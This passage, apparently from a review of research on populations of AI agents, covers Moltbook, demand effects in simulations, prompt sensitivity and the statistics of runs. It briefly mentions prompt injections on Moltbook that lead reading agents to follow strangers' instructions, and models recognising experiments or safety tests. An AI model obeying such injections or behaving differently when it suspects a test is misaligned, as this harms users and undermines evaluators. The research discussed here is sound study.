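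The average overlap of only 1.9% between owners' and agents' vocabulary in *Form Without Function* (2026) doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an agent can differ greatly from its owner and still be more like that owner than like anyone else. The overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the total number of distinct words across both, so two short texts about the same subject may score very low. It is better to compare an owner's own agent with somebody else's, as *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* does.

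An agent's public profile is a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Form Without Function*, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Feng and colleagues found that 5.8% of posts were unusually close to the author's self-description, compared with the 5% expected from random pairing. Personas may still have an effect, because the private files that OpenClaw gives to the model can differ from the public profile.

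Other networks restrict what owners can do. On *AI-Gram* (2026), an image-sharing network with 1,007 agents, people can like posts but can't post, comment or follow. Agents there have replied to each other's images in chains of up to 60. Their prompts contained no instruction to keep the chains going, but the designers gave them a special action for replying with an image. Restricting owners in this way rules out ghostwritten posts, but the agents' behavior can still reflect how people designed them.

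### Similar agents, toxic posts and a reminder

Chirper.ai, an older network for AI agents, provides a much longer record. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year. As in human networks, the agents showed homophily (a tendency to connect with similar agents) and social influence (connected agents affecting each other's behaviour).

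Their finding of influence contrasts with Li and colleagues' results on Moltbook. Influence may appear over a year but not over two weeks, and agents work differently on the two networks. It is also notoriously hard to tell whether similar agents became alike through contact or connected because they were already alike. Owners can contribute to the second, since two agents whose owners gave them a passion for football may find each other without either having changed.

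Hashemi and Macy also studied political leanings and toxic language, and found that toxic posting follows different structural patterns among agents than among people. They propose an intervention called Chain of Social Thought, which reminds agents to avoid harmful posts, and report that it is effective. An owner who wants an offensive agent could leave the reminder out. A network like Moltbook could include it in the instructions that agents download at every heartbeat, but owners could still tell their agents to ignore it.

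### Does it matter if the agents were role-playing?

Astral Codex Ten argues that the difference between real and role-played behaviour matters less than people think. If a man at a Renaissance fair plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, there is little point in insisting that he was only pretending. Likewise, pretending to write a program is the same as writing it if the program works.

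The essay proposes two practical tests. The first is whether a post has real causes, for example whether an agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project is actually working on one and complains more when the work goes badly. The second is whether a post has real effects, for example whether agents whose religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath stop using them in their owners' work that day.

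Moltbook's record on these tests is mixed. One agent, thanking another for a new workflow, said it used to spend weeks debating software designs, which was impossible because such agents had existed for only a few weeks. But Eudaemon_0 apparently picked up the Islamic concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from another agent and then mentioned it repeatedly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a feature of the owner's app had kept the idea in the agent's prompt. Li also cites a finding that 2.6% of content contained prompt injections, which can do damage whoever wrote them because they are designed to make an agent that reads them follow a stranger's instructions.

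The argument holds for harm, because someone whose files an agent deletes is no better off if the agent was playing a character. But it doesn't follow that Moltbook shows what agents do when nobody prompts them. The computer scientist Simon Willison, quoted in TechRadar, thinks the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. We would still need to know whether an ordinary assistant would write such posts without a dramatic persona, a site that suggests discussing "agent life", or an owner hoping to go viral.

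Researchers could find out how much owners contribute by recruiting some who agree to share their agents' files and every instruction they give. They could then randomly assign some agents to run for a month without their owners' intervention, and let owners prompt the rest as they liked. If manifestos and religions appeared only in the second group, that would be much better evidence of the owners' role than the timing of posts.

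## Do the results come from the agents or from the experimenter's instructions?

On Moltbook, owners' private instructions could explain posts that looked like the agents' own ideas. Researchers who design an environment write the instructions themselves and often publish them, so outsiders can check whether the result was already in the instructions.

### The panic button

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, suspected that safety precautions caused some of the results of sensory deprivation experiments. His laboratory left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, with no sensory deprivation. One group had signed release forms and was given a red "panic button". The other group had no button and believed they were only there as a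 comparison. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences passed a fairly lenient statistical test.

Orne called the cues that convey an experimenter's hypothesis "demand characteristics". A demand effect is the change in behaviour that follows when a subject guesses what the experimenter expects. Orne thought that most volunteers want to be a "good subject" and help the study succeed, largely without realising it. People who notice the hypothesis too clearly may instead shift their behaviour against it, because they are trying too hard to be honest.

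Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model may produce a result because the experimenter asked for it in the prompt. Its training text also describes many famous experiments, so it may recognise one and reproduce the textbook outcome.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common both problems are. Its researchers searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found 350 papers containing 576 simulation studies. They checked each study against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

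| Principle | What a study should do | Studies that did |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Let agents react to what other agents did, not to figures the researcher supplied | 92.6% |
| Memory | Let agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Avoid telling agents to behave in the way the study hopes to observe | 46.7% |
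| Unawareness | Keep agents from working out what the study is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The rest did not publish enough detail to judge. The percentages in the table also leave out studies with missing information. Because those studies may well have failed, the researchers regard these figures as upper bounds.

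### Can a model tell what the experiment is about?

To test for unawareness of a study's aim, the researchers gave a model the study's original instructions, followed by a message telling it to forget them. The message also asked it to infer what the user wanted, say whether this was a replication of a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Three language models judged whether the answer was right. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, correctly identified the study's aim in 65.2% of cases. A study failed the test if at least three of the six identified its aim.

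The models recognised classic games most easily. They identified 95% of bargaining experiments, in which players divide a sum of money, and 91% of experiments on public goods and shared resources, the category that includes GovSim's lake.

In an earlier pilot, older models such as GPT-4o recognised only 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, because a stronger model has learned about more experiments and needs fewer hints to recognise one. The paper that reports the study may even be in a newer model's training data. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, chosen in a different way, which may explain some of the rise. Testing the older models on the same 576 sets of instructions would show how much.

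The test shows that a model can identify an experiment when asked, but the question itself reveals that there is something to identify, so the model might not notice the experiment while taking part. Orne had used a similar method on people. He showed them the procedure without running it and asked what they thought the experimenter wanted to prove. He also asked them to behave as if they had been through it, so that he could compare their behaviour with that of the real subjects. Even then, he called the method an approximation and not a proof. The audit did not include such a comparison for the 576 studies, so the 65.2% figure does not measure the share of results that recognition distorted.

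In some games, it is hard to see how an agent could understand the payoffs without also recognizing most of what the researchers want to study. In a public goods game, for example, an agent that understands the payoffs knows that everyone gains if all contribute and that each player does better by holding back.

Recognizing a scenario also doesn't determine what an agent will do. GovSim's agents were probably trained on text about the tragedy of the commons, but most groups still emptied the lake. In the naming game, agents may converge because they know the textbook result, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected. But that wouldn't easily explain why populations of Llama agents prefer one meaningless letter to another, since that preference isn't in any textbook.

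### How much steering is too much?

To check for minimal control, the same six models read each prompt alongside the study's goal and judged whether the prompt pushed agents towards that goal. On average, they flagged 50.6% of the prompts.

The models behind that average disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The researchers also compared the models with a human verdict on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi and Qwen. The mean was 0.49, which is moderate agreement at best, and the sample was small.

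The models also often mistook an assigned personality for steering, while the human experts accepted it as a normal way to make agents differ. This error would make studies look worse than they are, so the 46.7% figure for minimal control may not be an upper bound after all. Steering still seems to be common, but "half of all prompts" is a rough estimate.

### Five experiments with the cues removed

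Reading a prompt can't show how much it changed the result, so the researchers reran five published experiments, first as designed and then with changes to meet the principles.

The clearest case is Liu and colleagues' (2024) simulation of fake news. Two of 30 agents start out believing a false story. Over 20 rounds, agents talk to one another, reflect on what they have heard and state whether they believe the story. In the original prompt, the researchers told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and instructed them to do the same, by favouring information that fits their existing beliefs. At the end, 56% of agents believed the story with this instruction, compared with 33% without it.

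Only the instruction changed, so it must have caused most or all of the difference. Agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the story, although taken literally it should have made those who didn't believe the story more sceptical. The opposite instruction, to favour information that contradicts existing beliefs, gave results closer to those with no instruction than to those with the original. The agents seem to have treated the mention of confirmation bias as a hint about how the story should end, which would make this a demand effect in Orne's sense. Without the hint, belief fell by about two-fifths, but a third of the agents still believed the story.

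The second experiment tested social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people try to make their friendships consistent. If two of your friends are enemies, the theory predicts that you will take a side. In the original study, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) used the prompt to tell an agent how it felt about two others and how one of them felt about the other, then asked whether its new opinion would be positive or negative. The revised version gave three agents personalities and let them talk, then asked them to write freely about each other. The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%.

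*The PIMMUR Principles* attributes this mainly to awareness. Agents given the original prompt mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is good evidence that they recognised it. When the researchers made the changes separately, interaction alone had almost no effect, giving agents different personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and the changes meant to prevent awareness lowered it by 26.

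But those last changes also removed information, because agents were no longer told who disliked whom and had to infer it from conversation. An agent that doesn't know its two friends are enemies has no reason to take a side, whether or not it knows Heider's theory. The measure changed too. Instead of agents answering "positive" or "negative" directly, a program rated the sentiment of free text. To isolate the effect of knowing the theory, the researchers could have kept the information and the measure the same and disguised the theory, for example by describing the same relationships in a story about an office.

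The claim that balance "vanishes" is also too strong. Three agents who each hold a positive or negative opinion of each of the other two can start in $2^6 = 64$ arrangements. If balance requires every pair to agree on whether they are friends or enemies, as the paper's definition suggests, only 5 of the 64 (8%) are balanced, and a final share of 34% would still be well above that.

In the telephone game, 15 agents pass on a message, each in its own words. Liu and colleagues (2025; a different group) told agents to do this "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed this phrase, messages drifted from the original significantly faster. This is unsurprising, and whether the phrase was a flaw is debatable. People playing the game normally try to repeat what they heard, so the instruction could count as part of the task. The instruction becomes a problem if the researcher then presents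 the accuracy as emerging from the agents.

The herding experiment tested whether agents give up their own answer to follow others. Cho and colleagues (2025) had listed the other agents' answers in the prompt. The auditors replaced the list with a conversation in which other agents argued for a chosen answer. Across 2,152 questions, herding became weaker, and the odds that an agent would switch fell by a factor of about 1.5. Again, the two versions differ in more than how recognisable they are, because a list of eight identical answers is a blunter signal than a discussion and could be more persuasive for that reason alone.

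One pattern persisted when the auditors revised the experiment. In the original network study by De Marzo and two colleagues (2023), agents join a group one at a time and choose whom to befriend. The prompt told newcomers how many friends everyone already had, and a few agents became hubs with very many connections. In the revised version, newcomers didn't see these numbers. They talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose on that basis. Hubs still appeared, and the distribution of friendships was statistically indistinguishable from the original, although the auditors used 300 agents instead of 2,500 to limit the cost.

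Hubs formed in both versions, but possibly for different reasons. In the original, newcomers could see which agents were popular and choose them for that reason. In the revised version they couldn't see popularity, so hubs may have formed because some agents made a better impression, or because early members met more newcomers.

Most of the five effects became weaker and one held up, which supports a more modest claim than the abstract's statement that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse". We also can't estimate from these results how many of the 576 studies would fail in the same way, because the researchers chose papers that already violated minimal control or unawareness. Where the audit names the model it used, the model is an old one (GPT-3.5 for fake news and the telephone game, Llama 3 for social balance, and GPT-4o mini for herding). The reruns did not include the models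 that recognised 65.2% of the experiments, so nobody has yet shown how far recognition changes those models' behaviour.

The researchers suggest testing this with models trained only on old text. Heider published his theory in 1946, so a model trained on nothing later than 1930 couldn't have learned it from a textbook. If groups of such agents still became balanced, recall of the theory would not explain it.

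### Which principles apply to a population of AI agents?

The audit covers claims about human society and explicitly excludes studies of whether a group of machines shows some behaviour, since such a group need not resemble people. That exempts much of the research on naming games, opinion formation and the Energy Society. Some of the audit's principles are still useful in that research, but for different reasons.

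Two of the audit's criteria, profile and realism, mostly don't apply when a simulation studies deployed AI agents rather than people. A company may well deploy fifty identical copies of one model, so a consensus that forms because the agents are all alike is a finding rather than a profile flaw. Realism should be tested against deployed agents instead of human data, and the simulated agents' memory should resemble that of deployed agents.

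Interaction between agents still matters whenever the claim is about a group. De Marzo and colleagues' more recent opinion experiments included it, because agents saw the opinions of other agents, who could revise those opinions in turn.

Minimal control matters whenever a study claims that a behaviour emerged. Under the audit, researchers can assign a trait if they want to study that trait, as Zhang and colleagues did with the values in their factory town. Companies give their agents plenty of instructions, so the most neutral prompt isn't always the best. A study of price-fixing should leave out any hint that sellers might cooperate, but keep an order to maximise profit if a real seller's agent would receive one.

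Unawareness matters if agents would act differently in a setting they took to be real, a concern that also arises when a model recognises a safety test. Open-ended societies such as Smallville did well on this measure. The six models recognised the aim in only 25% of cases, compared with 65.2% overall, perhaps because such societies have no single aim to recognise. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the agents took the setting to be real. None of the ten studies in this group met the realism principle. That principle seems the wrong test for Moltbook, which the audit gives as an example of the group, because its agents are a population of machines in their own right.

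### The same instructions in different words

A prompt can be free of hints and still shape the result through its wording. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, studied this with Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. They needed a case with a known right answer, so they asked agents to imitate a standard mathematical model of opinion. In that model, an agent's next opinion is the average opinion of those neighbours whose views are close enough to its own:

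$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} x_j(t), \qquad |x_i(t) - x_j(t)| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } j \text{ in } N_i$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s opinion between −1 and 1, $N_i$ is the set of neighbours that influence it, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in opinion at which a neighbour still has influence. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.9 and an agent at 0.2 has neighbours at 0.4, 0.8 and −0.8. The last neighbour is 1.0 away and has no effect, so the agent moves to 0.6, the average of the other two.

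The language-model agents read posts about free markets and planned economies and wrote an updated opinion. Ju and colleagues used a further prompt to convert this text back into a number. They originally asked whether the opinion's direction was 1, with −1 to be chosen otherwise, and then slightly reworded the prompt to ask whether it was 1 or −1. With the new wording, the share of Llama 2's opinions on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0% when every agent was connected to every other, but only from 15.5% to 18.4% when about half of the pairs were connected.

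Ju and colleagues used the reworded prompt only to extract opinions from finished text, so the 44% reflects a fault in measurement more than a change in how agents influenced each other. They also fed the mathematical model's values back in at every step, which kept errors from building up. In an ordinary simulation, one step's misreading could become the next step's input. Just removing line breaks and apostrophes reduced Llama 3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 on a scale from −5 to 5.

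More recent models still have this problem. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt always described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, but the description was formatted as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats, with 30 runs of each. The same change moved cooperation by 1 point in another of the four models they tested, so a check on one model provides little evidence about another.

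This raises a doubt about the audit's own reruns, since deleting an instruction also changes the wording. To check for this, the auditors rephrased the fake-news prompts without changing their meaning. The version with the bias instruction still produced more believers, though the gap was 16 points instead of 23. So the instruction's content mattered, but the size of its effect depended on the phrasing.

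Ye and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on how many such changes it has survived. A study that only suggests a possibility needs a modest check, a study that explains why something happens needs a stronger check, and a study that recommends a policy needs the strongest. By this standard, the five prompts that De Marzo and colleagues tried support the general claim that agents conform to a majority, but not a prediction that a group will get stuck on a particular topic.

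## How many runs, agents and days does a claim need?

When Ye and colleagues compared prompt formats, they ran each version 30 times and treated each run as one observation. Counting agents instead can make the sample look larger than it is, because many simulations have far more agents than runs.

Suppose a researcher simulates a town of 100 agents, and 70 of them end up supporting a new tax, most of them because of one early speech. In a second run, nobody might make that speech, and only 30 agents might support the tax. The 100 opinions from the first run describe that town well, but they are weak evidence of how often such towns favour the tax. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating such opinions as independent observations. It recommends summarising each independent run by one number and comparing those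 numbers.

### What a hundred agents are worth

Statisticians measure the problem with a correlation $r$, the share of all the variation between agents that comes from differences between worlds. It is 0 if agents in the same world are no more alike than agents from different worlds, and 1 if all the agents in each world are identical. The average of $n$ independent agents has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single agent. Correlation multiplies this by $1+(n-1)r$, because each agent shares some of its variation with the $n-1$ others. A world of $n$ agents is therefore worth

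$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 100 agents and $r = 0.2$, this is $100/20.8$, or about five. Adding agents hardly helps, since 1,000 of them would still be worth just under five, and the value can never exceed $1/r$. Splitting the original 100 agents into ten separate worlds of ten would make them worth about 36.

This ceiling assumes that $r$ stays the same as the group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows $r$ to fall with team size. If $r$ fell to 0.02 in a group of 100, those agents would be equivalent to about 34 independent ones. Researchers therefore need to measure $r$ at the group size they use, which takes several worlds because $r$ is estimated from the differences between them.

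Mixing models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. More runs would not reveal these shared errors, because they would appear in every run.

### Do clones stay independent once they talk?

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects identical agents. In each run, eight copies of one Qwen3 model had to divide a budget, which was either a $10 million community grant or $5 million to help a company adapt to AI. Half of the agents received a private brief that favoured one set of priorities, and the other half received a different brief.

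In the main condition, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, but only with others who had the same brief. In the comparison condition, they received the same briefs but never talked. All agents took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after. The researchers added up how far each agent's scores moved on five traits.

Agents that talked moved by an average of 1.68 points in the grant scenario, compared with 0.76 for those that didn't. The difference of 0.92 is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, and the other scenario gave almost the same result. To test the difference, the researchers reduced each run to one number and calculated how often dividing the runs at random would produce a gap that large. The eight runs with conversation and five without can be divided into groups of those sizes in 1,287 ways. Only the actual division gave a gap that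 large, so $p = 0.0008$.

Another condition makes the title's claim less certain. Agents that wrote alone for 30 rounds moved by 1.45 points in the grant scenario, about three-quarters of the extra movement seen with conversation, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Much of the change may therefore come from accumulating a long history, whether or not anyone else contributes to it.

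Surprisingly, the highest measured correlation, $r$ = 0.129, came from agents that never interacted. At that value, 40 agents gave only as much information as 21 independent ones. For agents that talked, $r$ was −0.079 in one scenario and 0.034 in the other. Interaction changed the agents' answers, but it did not make the size of the change more alike within a run. For example, if every agent in every run moved by the same amount, the average would change but $r$ would stay at zero.

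These estimates are imprecise because each comes from only five or eight runs. Each run also contained two groups that never talked to each other, and a difference between the groups could hide similarity within each group.

Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each interacting population as one observation and pairing it with a control in which agents don't interact. This is good advice because agents that share a history can influence each other even if one questionnaire doesn't detect it. The unit of observation can also change the result. In the grant scenario, the briefs alone had a significant effect on the personality scores when the researchers treated each agent as an observation ($p = 0.014$), but not when they treated each run as one ($p = 0.125$).

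The same reasoning gives a minimum number of runs. Six runs can be assigned to two conditions, three to each, in 20 ways, so a two-sided test of this kind can't give a $p$ below 0.10, however large the effect. The lowest possible $p$ is 0.03 with four runs per condition and 0.008 with five. The study of values in a factory town used three runs per level, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used three per condition. Hansen and colleagues, who used five, describe their results as evidence of possible dynamics rather than definitive claims about agents in general.

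### When nothing bad happens

Safety researchers often want to show that something is rare. If a harmful event has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$.

If 60 runs of a simulated market produce no price-fixing, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, so a company that operated 1,000 such markets might see price-fixing in 50 of them. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without price-fixing to lower that upper limit to one in 1,000.

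The approximation works for more than about 30 runs. For a single run, the exact bound is 95%. The all-Claude town in Emergence World had no crimes in 15 days, but that run alone is compatible with crime in almost every repetition. The agents' thousands of actions don't lower this bound, because they all come from the same run.

Test cases can be related too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and suggests the same correction as a rough guide. For example, 300 prompts written from ten templates, with $r = 0.2$ within each template, are worth about 44 independent ones. If none of the 300 causes harm, the upper bound is about 7% instead of 1%. In that case $r$ can't be estimated from the results, because they don't vary.

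The bound holds only for the setting that produced the runs, with the same model, instructions, tools and length. It also assumes that the researchers would have noticed the event. The crime totals in Emergence World, for example, did not include lies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) makes the same point about medicine, where studies that actively search for side effects find many more than studies that wait for reports.

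### Will a small group's behaviour survive in a large one?

Repeating a small simulation doesn't show what happens in a large one. In the naming game, one model's groups reversed their members' initial preference only when they had at least six agents. Testing every size is expensive, so Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, try to predict the size at which a social mechanism stops working. They write its effect in a population of $N$ agents as

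$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}$$

Here $j$ is a route by which information reaches an agent, $q_j$ is the share of decisions that information from that route reaches, and $\Delta_j$ is how much the information changes a decision when it does. Researchers can often calculate $q_j$ from the program's code. They measure $\Delta_j$ by giving a model single decisions to make, without running a society.

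In a simulation with simple programmed agents, each victim of an agent who refused to share told four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 0.75 to 0.013. If gossip halved giving in each decision it reached, its total effect would fall from about 0.38 to less than 0.01, even though no agent had become more forgiving. A public record kept the share near 0.93 at every population size, so the effect would persist.

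The theory predicts that gossip fails at a population size proportional to the number of agents each message reaches times the number of rounds it lasts. Gossip should therefore fail at the same size whether messages reach four agents and last ten rounds or reach eight and last five. In the first test, the failure point should have risen in direct proportion to this product (an exponent of 1), but the measured exponent was 0.245. Wu and Xiao suspected that new messages were pushing old ones out of the agents' limited memory. They removed the limit, changed how they defined failure, and got an exponent of 1.00. Because they changed both things together, the second result doesn't prove their explanation of the first.

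Another experiment used a society of language-model agents with one programmed to be selfish. With eight agents, gossip led to ten punishments. With 64, it led to none in 945 opportunities, because the gossip was never available to agents when they made relevant decisions. A researcher who saw only the larger society might conclude that these agents don't punish selfishness.

Other tests had mixed results. The method correctly predicted all twenty values for an existing library of cooperation games, but the games were deterministic, so this tested only the calculation. For a published model of agents with limited memory, the method predicted the shape of the curve, but its predicted failure point was too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

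Another test varied the stated population size and told agents how many participants had reported a partner and what percentage that was. One model's responses followed the predicted curve. Another model's responses were predicted not to depend on population size, but they changed sharply once the percentage crossed a threshold. The method therefore seems useful for choosing which population sizes to test, but too imprecise to replace the tests.

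### Why a longer run is a different test

A short run can miss effects that build slowly. In Zheng's experiment, agents who talked to each other used increasingly similar wording between rounds 5 and 30, so a five-round study would have underestimated the effect. The researchers tested personality immediately after the last round, so it's unknown whether any change in personality lasts. Wu and Xiao warn that a fixed time limit can make a mechanism that works slowly look as if it has failed.

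It therefore helps to record when each run fails as well as whether it does, as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends for single agents. Suppose half of all towns collapse within 15 days. If every collapse happens in the first two days, a town that survives the first week is probably safe for the second, but if collapses are spread evenly, it is still at risk.

More days don't replace more runs, because each day in a town depends on the days before it. A town may also go for weeks without a crisis that would test it, so Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World to let researchers stage shocks, such as sudden scarcity or an agent that turns against the others. Researchers can then see whether the damage spreads and whether the population recovers.

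### Repeating a run when the model has changed

Repeating a run assumes that the system hasn't changed, but companies can update a model without changing its name. Wu and Xiao found that the rate at which agents gave to a stranger rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days under one model name. The direction of the main effects was more stable. Agents still gave less to a partner with a bad report, and a report about somebody else still made no difference. Wu and Xiao recommend publishing the model's identity and the date with every rate.

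One of the smaller comparisons in Zheng's study has a related problem, because the DeepSeek agents that talked and those that didn't ran under different model identifiers. A change of model could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

Live data also make runs harder to compare. Emergence World uses current weather and news, so two runs in different weeks differ in their inputs as well as by chance. Researchers could save the data from one period and replay it to every population, but the agents' world would then no longer match the live internet.

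### What changes when predictions come first

With so many possible measures, sizes and time limits, a researcher can easily find some pattern after the fact. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tried to prevent this by preregistration, publishing the predictions, the criteria for success and the rules for reaching a verdict before running the experiments. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

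In the first experiment, agents received clues about a hidden state of the world and bet against each other. In the second, 20 agents chose repeatedly among 16 positions. They earned a bonus for choosing the position the designer preferred, but a competing reward was highest at another. The theory predicted that the population would shift gradually as the bonus or the reward changed.

| Prediction | Condition set in advance | Result | Verdict |
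|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in growth of wealth match differences in information | Error of at most 0.05 units | Largest error 0.046 | Passed |
| Better-informed agents end up richer | Correct order in 4 of 5 markets | 4 of 5 | Passed |
| Agents with identical clues end up equally rich | Within 10% in 4 of 5 markets | 2 of the 4 that could be scored | Failed |
| The population shifts gradually, following a formula | At least 6 of 9 conditions spread out enough to test it | 0 of 9 | Cannot answer |
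| Reducing the reward works better than raising the bonus | Difference larger than a defined noise level | Noise level could not be calculated | Inconclusive |

The first result came from an easy test, even though the prediction was fixed in advance. The equation is true by definition if the agents state exactly the right probabilities, so the result mainly shows that Opus 4.8 reports probabilities accurately.

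The failed prediction is more informative. Identical agents with the same information could end up with very different fortunes because they bet nearly everything each round. When chance led one of them to place a different bet, it could lose all its money and never recover.

The rules fixed in advance mattered most in the second experiment. The formula applied to a condition only if the agents stayed spread out, with a variance of at least 5.31. The highest variance across the nine conditions was 1.41, because the agents nearly always gathered in one place. Without the rules, a researcher might have treated this as evidence against the formula, but Qian reported that the experiment couldn't test it. The noise level in the last row depended on the same missing data, and Qian didn't substitute another value.

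Qian amended the plan three times, each time before the runs that the change affected. The third amendment followed a faulty first attempt in which only 36% of the agents' market bets were readable. Qian fixed the output format and repeated only the affected parts, which readers can check in the public record. Wu and Xiao also recorded their predictions in advance, but only internally.

The 72 runs also show the danger of relying on a single run. In one condition, seven of eight identical populations settled at or near the competing reward, and the eighth settled almost exactly where the designer wanted. If one population in eight behaves differently, a study with three runs has a 67% chance of missing it, and it takes 23 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which ran a simulated forum 30 times for 30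 days each, treats such variation as part of the result rather than averaging it out.

Cost does not always justify doing fewer runs. Qian's whole project cost $138.76. Anyone can use the saved model outputs to repeat the analysis for free, but not to test whether new runs would agree.

Qian concludes that interventions either switch such a population from one stable state to another or do nothing. In the same divided condition, cutting the highest competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4 moved all eight populations to the desired position, while raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not. The bonus increase was much smaller than the cut, and it left the bonus below the highest competing reward. Qian labels this comparison exploratory, and it comes from one model in one game. The runs suggest a prediction to test next, that populations will switch when the bonus exceeds the highest competing reward.

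## Do populations of models behave like groups of people?

Running a simulation many times can show how a population of models behaves in one setting, but not whether people would behave the same way. The difference matters whenever agents are used in place of people, yet only about a third of the studies in the PIMMUR audit compared their results with human data.

### What would count as a match?

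A simulation can match people's average behaviour, the spread around that average, or the effect of an intervention such as a new rule, but matching one does not guarantee matching the others.

Suppose 100 people each receive 20 points and choose how many to put into a common pot. Half contribute everything and half contribute nothing, so the average is 10. In a simulation of this game, all 100 agents contribute 10. The simulation reproduces the average contribution but not the behavior of any individual person.

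The Wasserstein distance measures this kind of gap as the smallest average change in individual choices that would turn one set of choices into the other. Here every agent would have to move from 10 to either 0 or 20, so the distance is 10 points, or 0.5 when divided by the 20-point range.

Now suppose a new rule requires everyone to contribute at least 5 points. If the people who gave nothing give 5 and nobody else changes, the average rises to 12.5. The agents already gave more than 5, so the simulation predicts no effect. Even if the agents' contributions were spread the same way as the people's, the prediction could still be wrong, because two groups can make the same choices for different reasons and react differently to a new rule.

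### Twelve models in classic games

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Raad Bin Tareaf compared twelve models with published human results. All twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and seven came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Copies of the same model played each other. In the public goods game, four agents each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds, and every point in the common pot gives each agent 0.4 points. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the offer.

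For most averages, Bin Tareaf fixed a margin before the runs, such as 10 percentage points for public goods contributions. A model counted as matching people only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely inside that margin.

| Measure | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | About 50% contributed | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, tenth round | About 15% contributed | 0 of 11 |
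| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game | Average gift of 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game | A convention forms | 10 of 12, in most runs |
| Committed minority that overturns a convention | 21–25% of the group | 0 of 7 |

In the public goods game, most models resembled people only at the start. People typically contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the eleven models contributed more by the end and three did not change. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15%, which is where people usually finish, to 0%. Contributions from a simple program that gives when others give, with no language model, fell from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern.

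Some of the matches are also weak. Qwen3-14B's groups contributed 50% in the first round, with no measurable variation between runs. The benchmark compares this figure only with a human average, so a group of identical agents, like the one above, would pass.

Bin Tareaf compared the full spread of choices in only one game. In that game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more. Requesting 19 beats an opponent who requests 20, 18 beats 19, and so on, so the choices suggest how many steps ahead a player reasons. People choose 17 most often.

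The Wasserstein distance from the human choices, as a share of the range, was 0.637 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.062 for Qwen3-32B. The distance for Qwen3-32B is equivalent to moving each choice by about half a point. But this close match was fragile. When Bin Tareaf changed the prompt's content, the share of games in which Qwen3-32B chose 17 varied by up to 44 percentage points, though each changed version had only two runs of 50 games.

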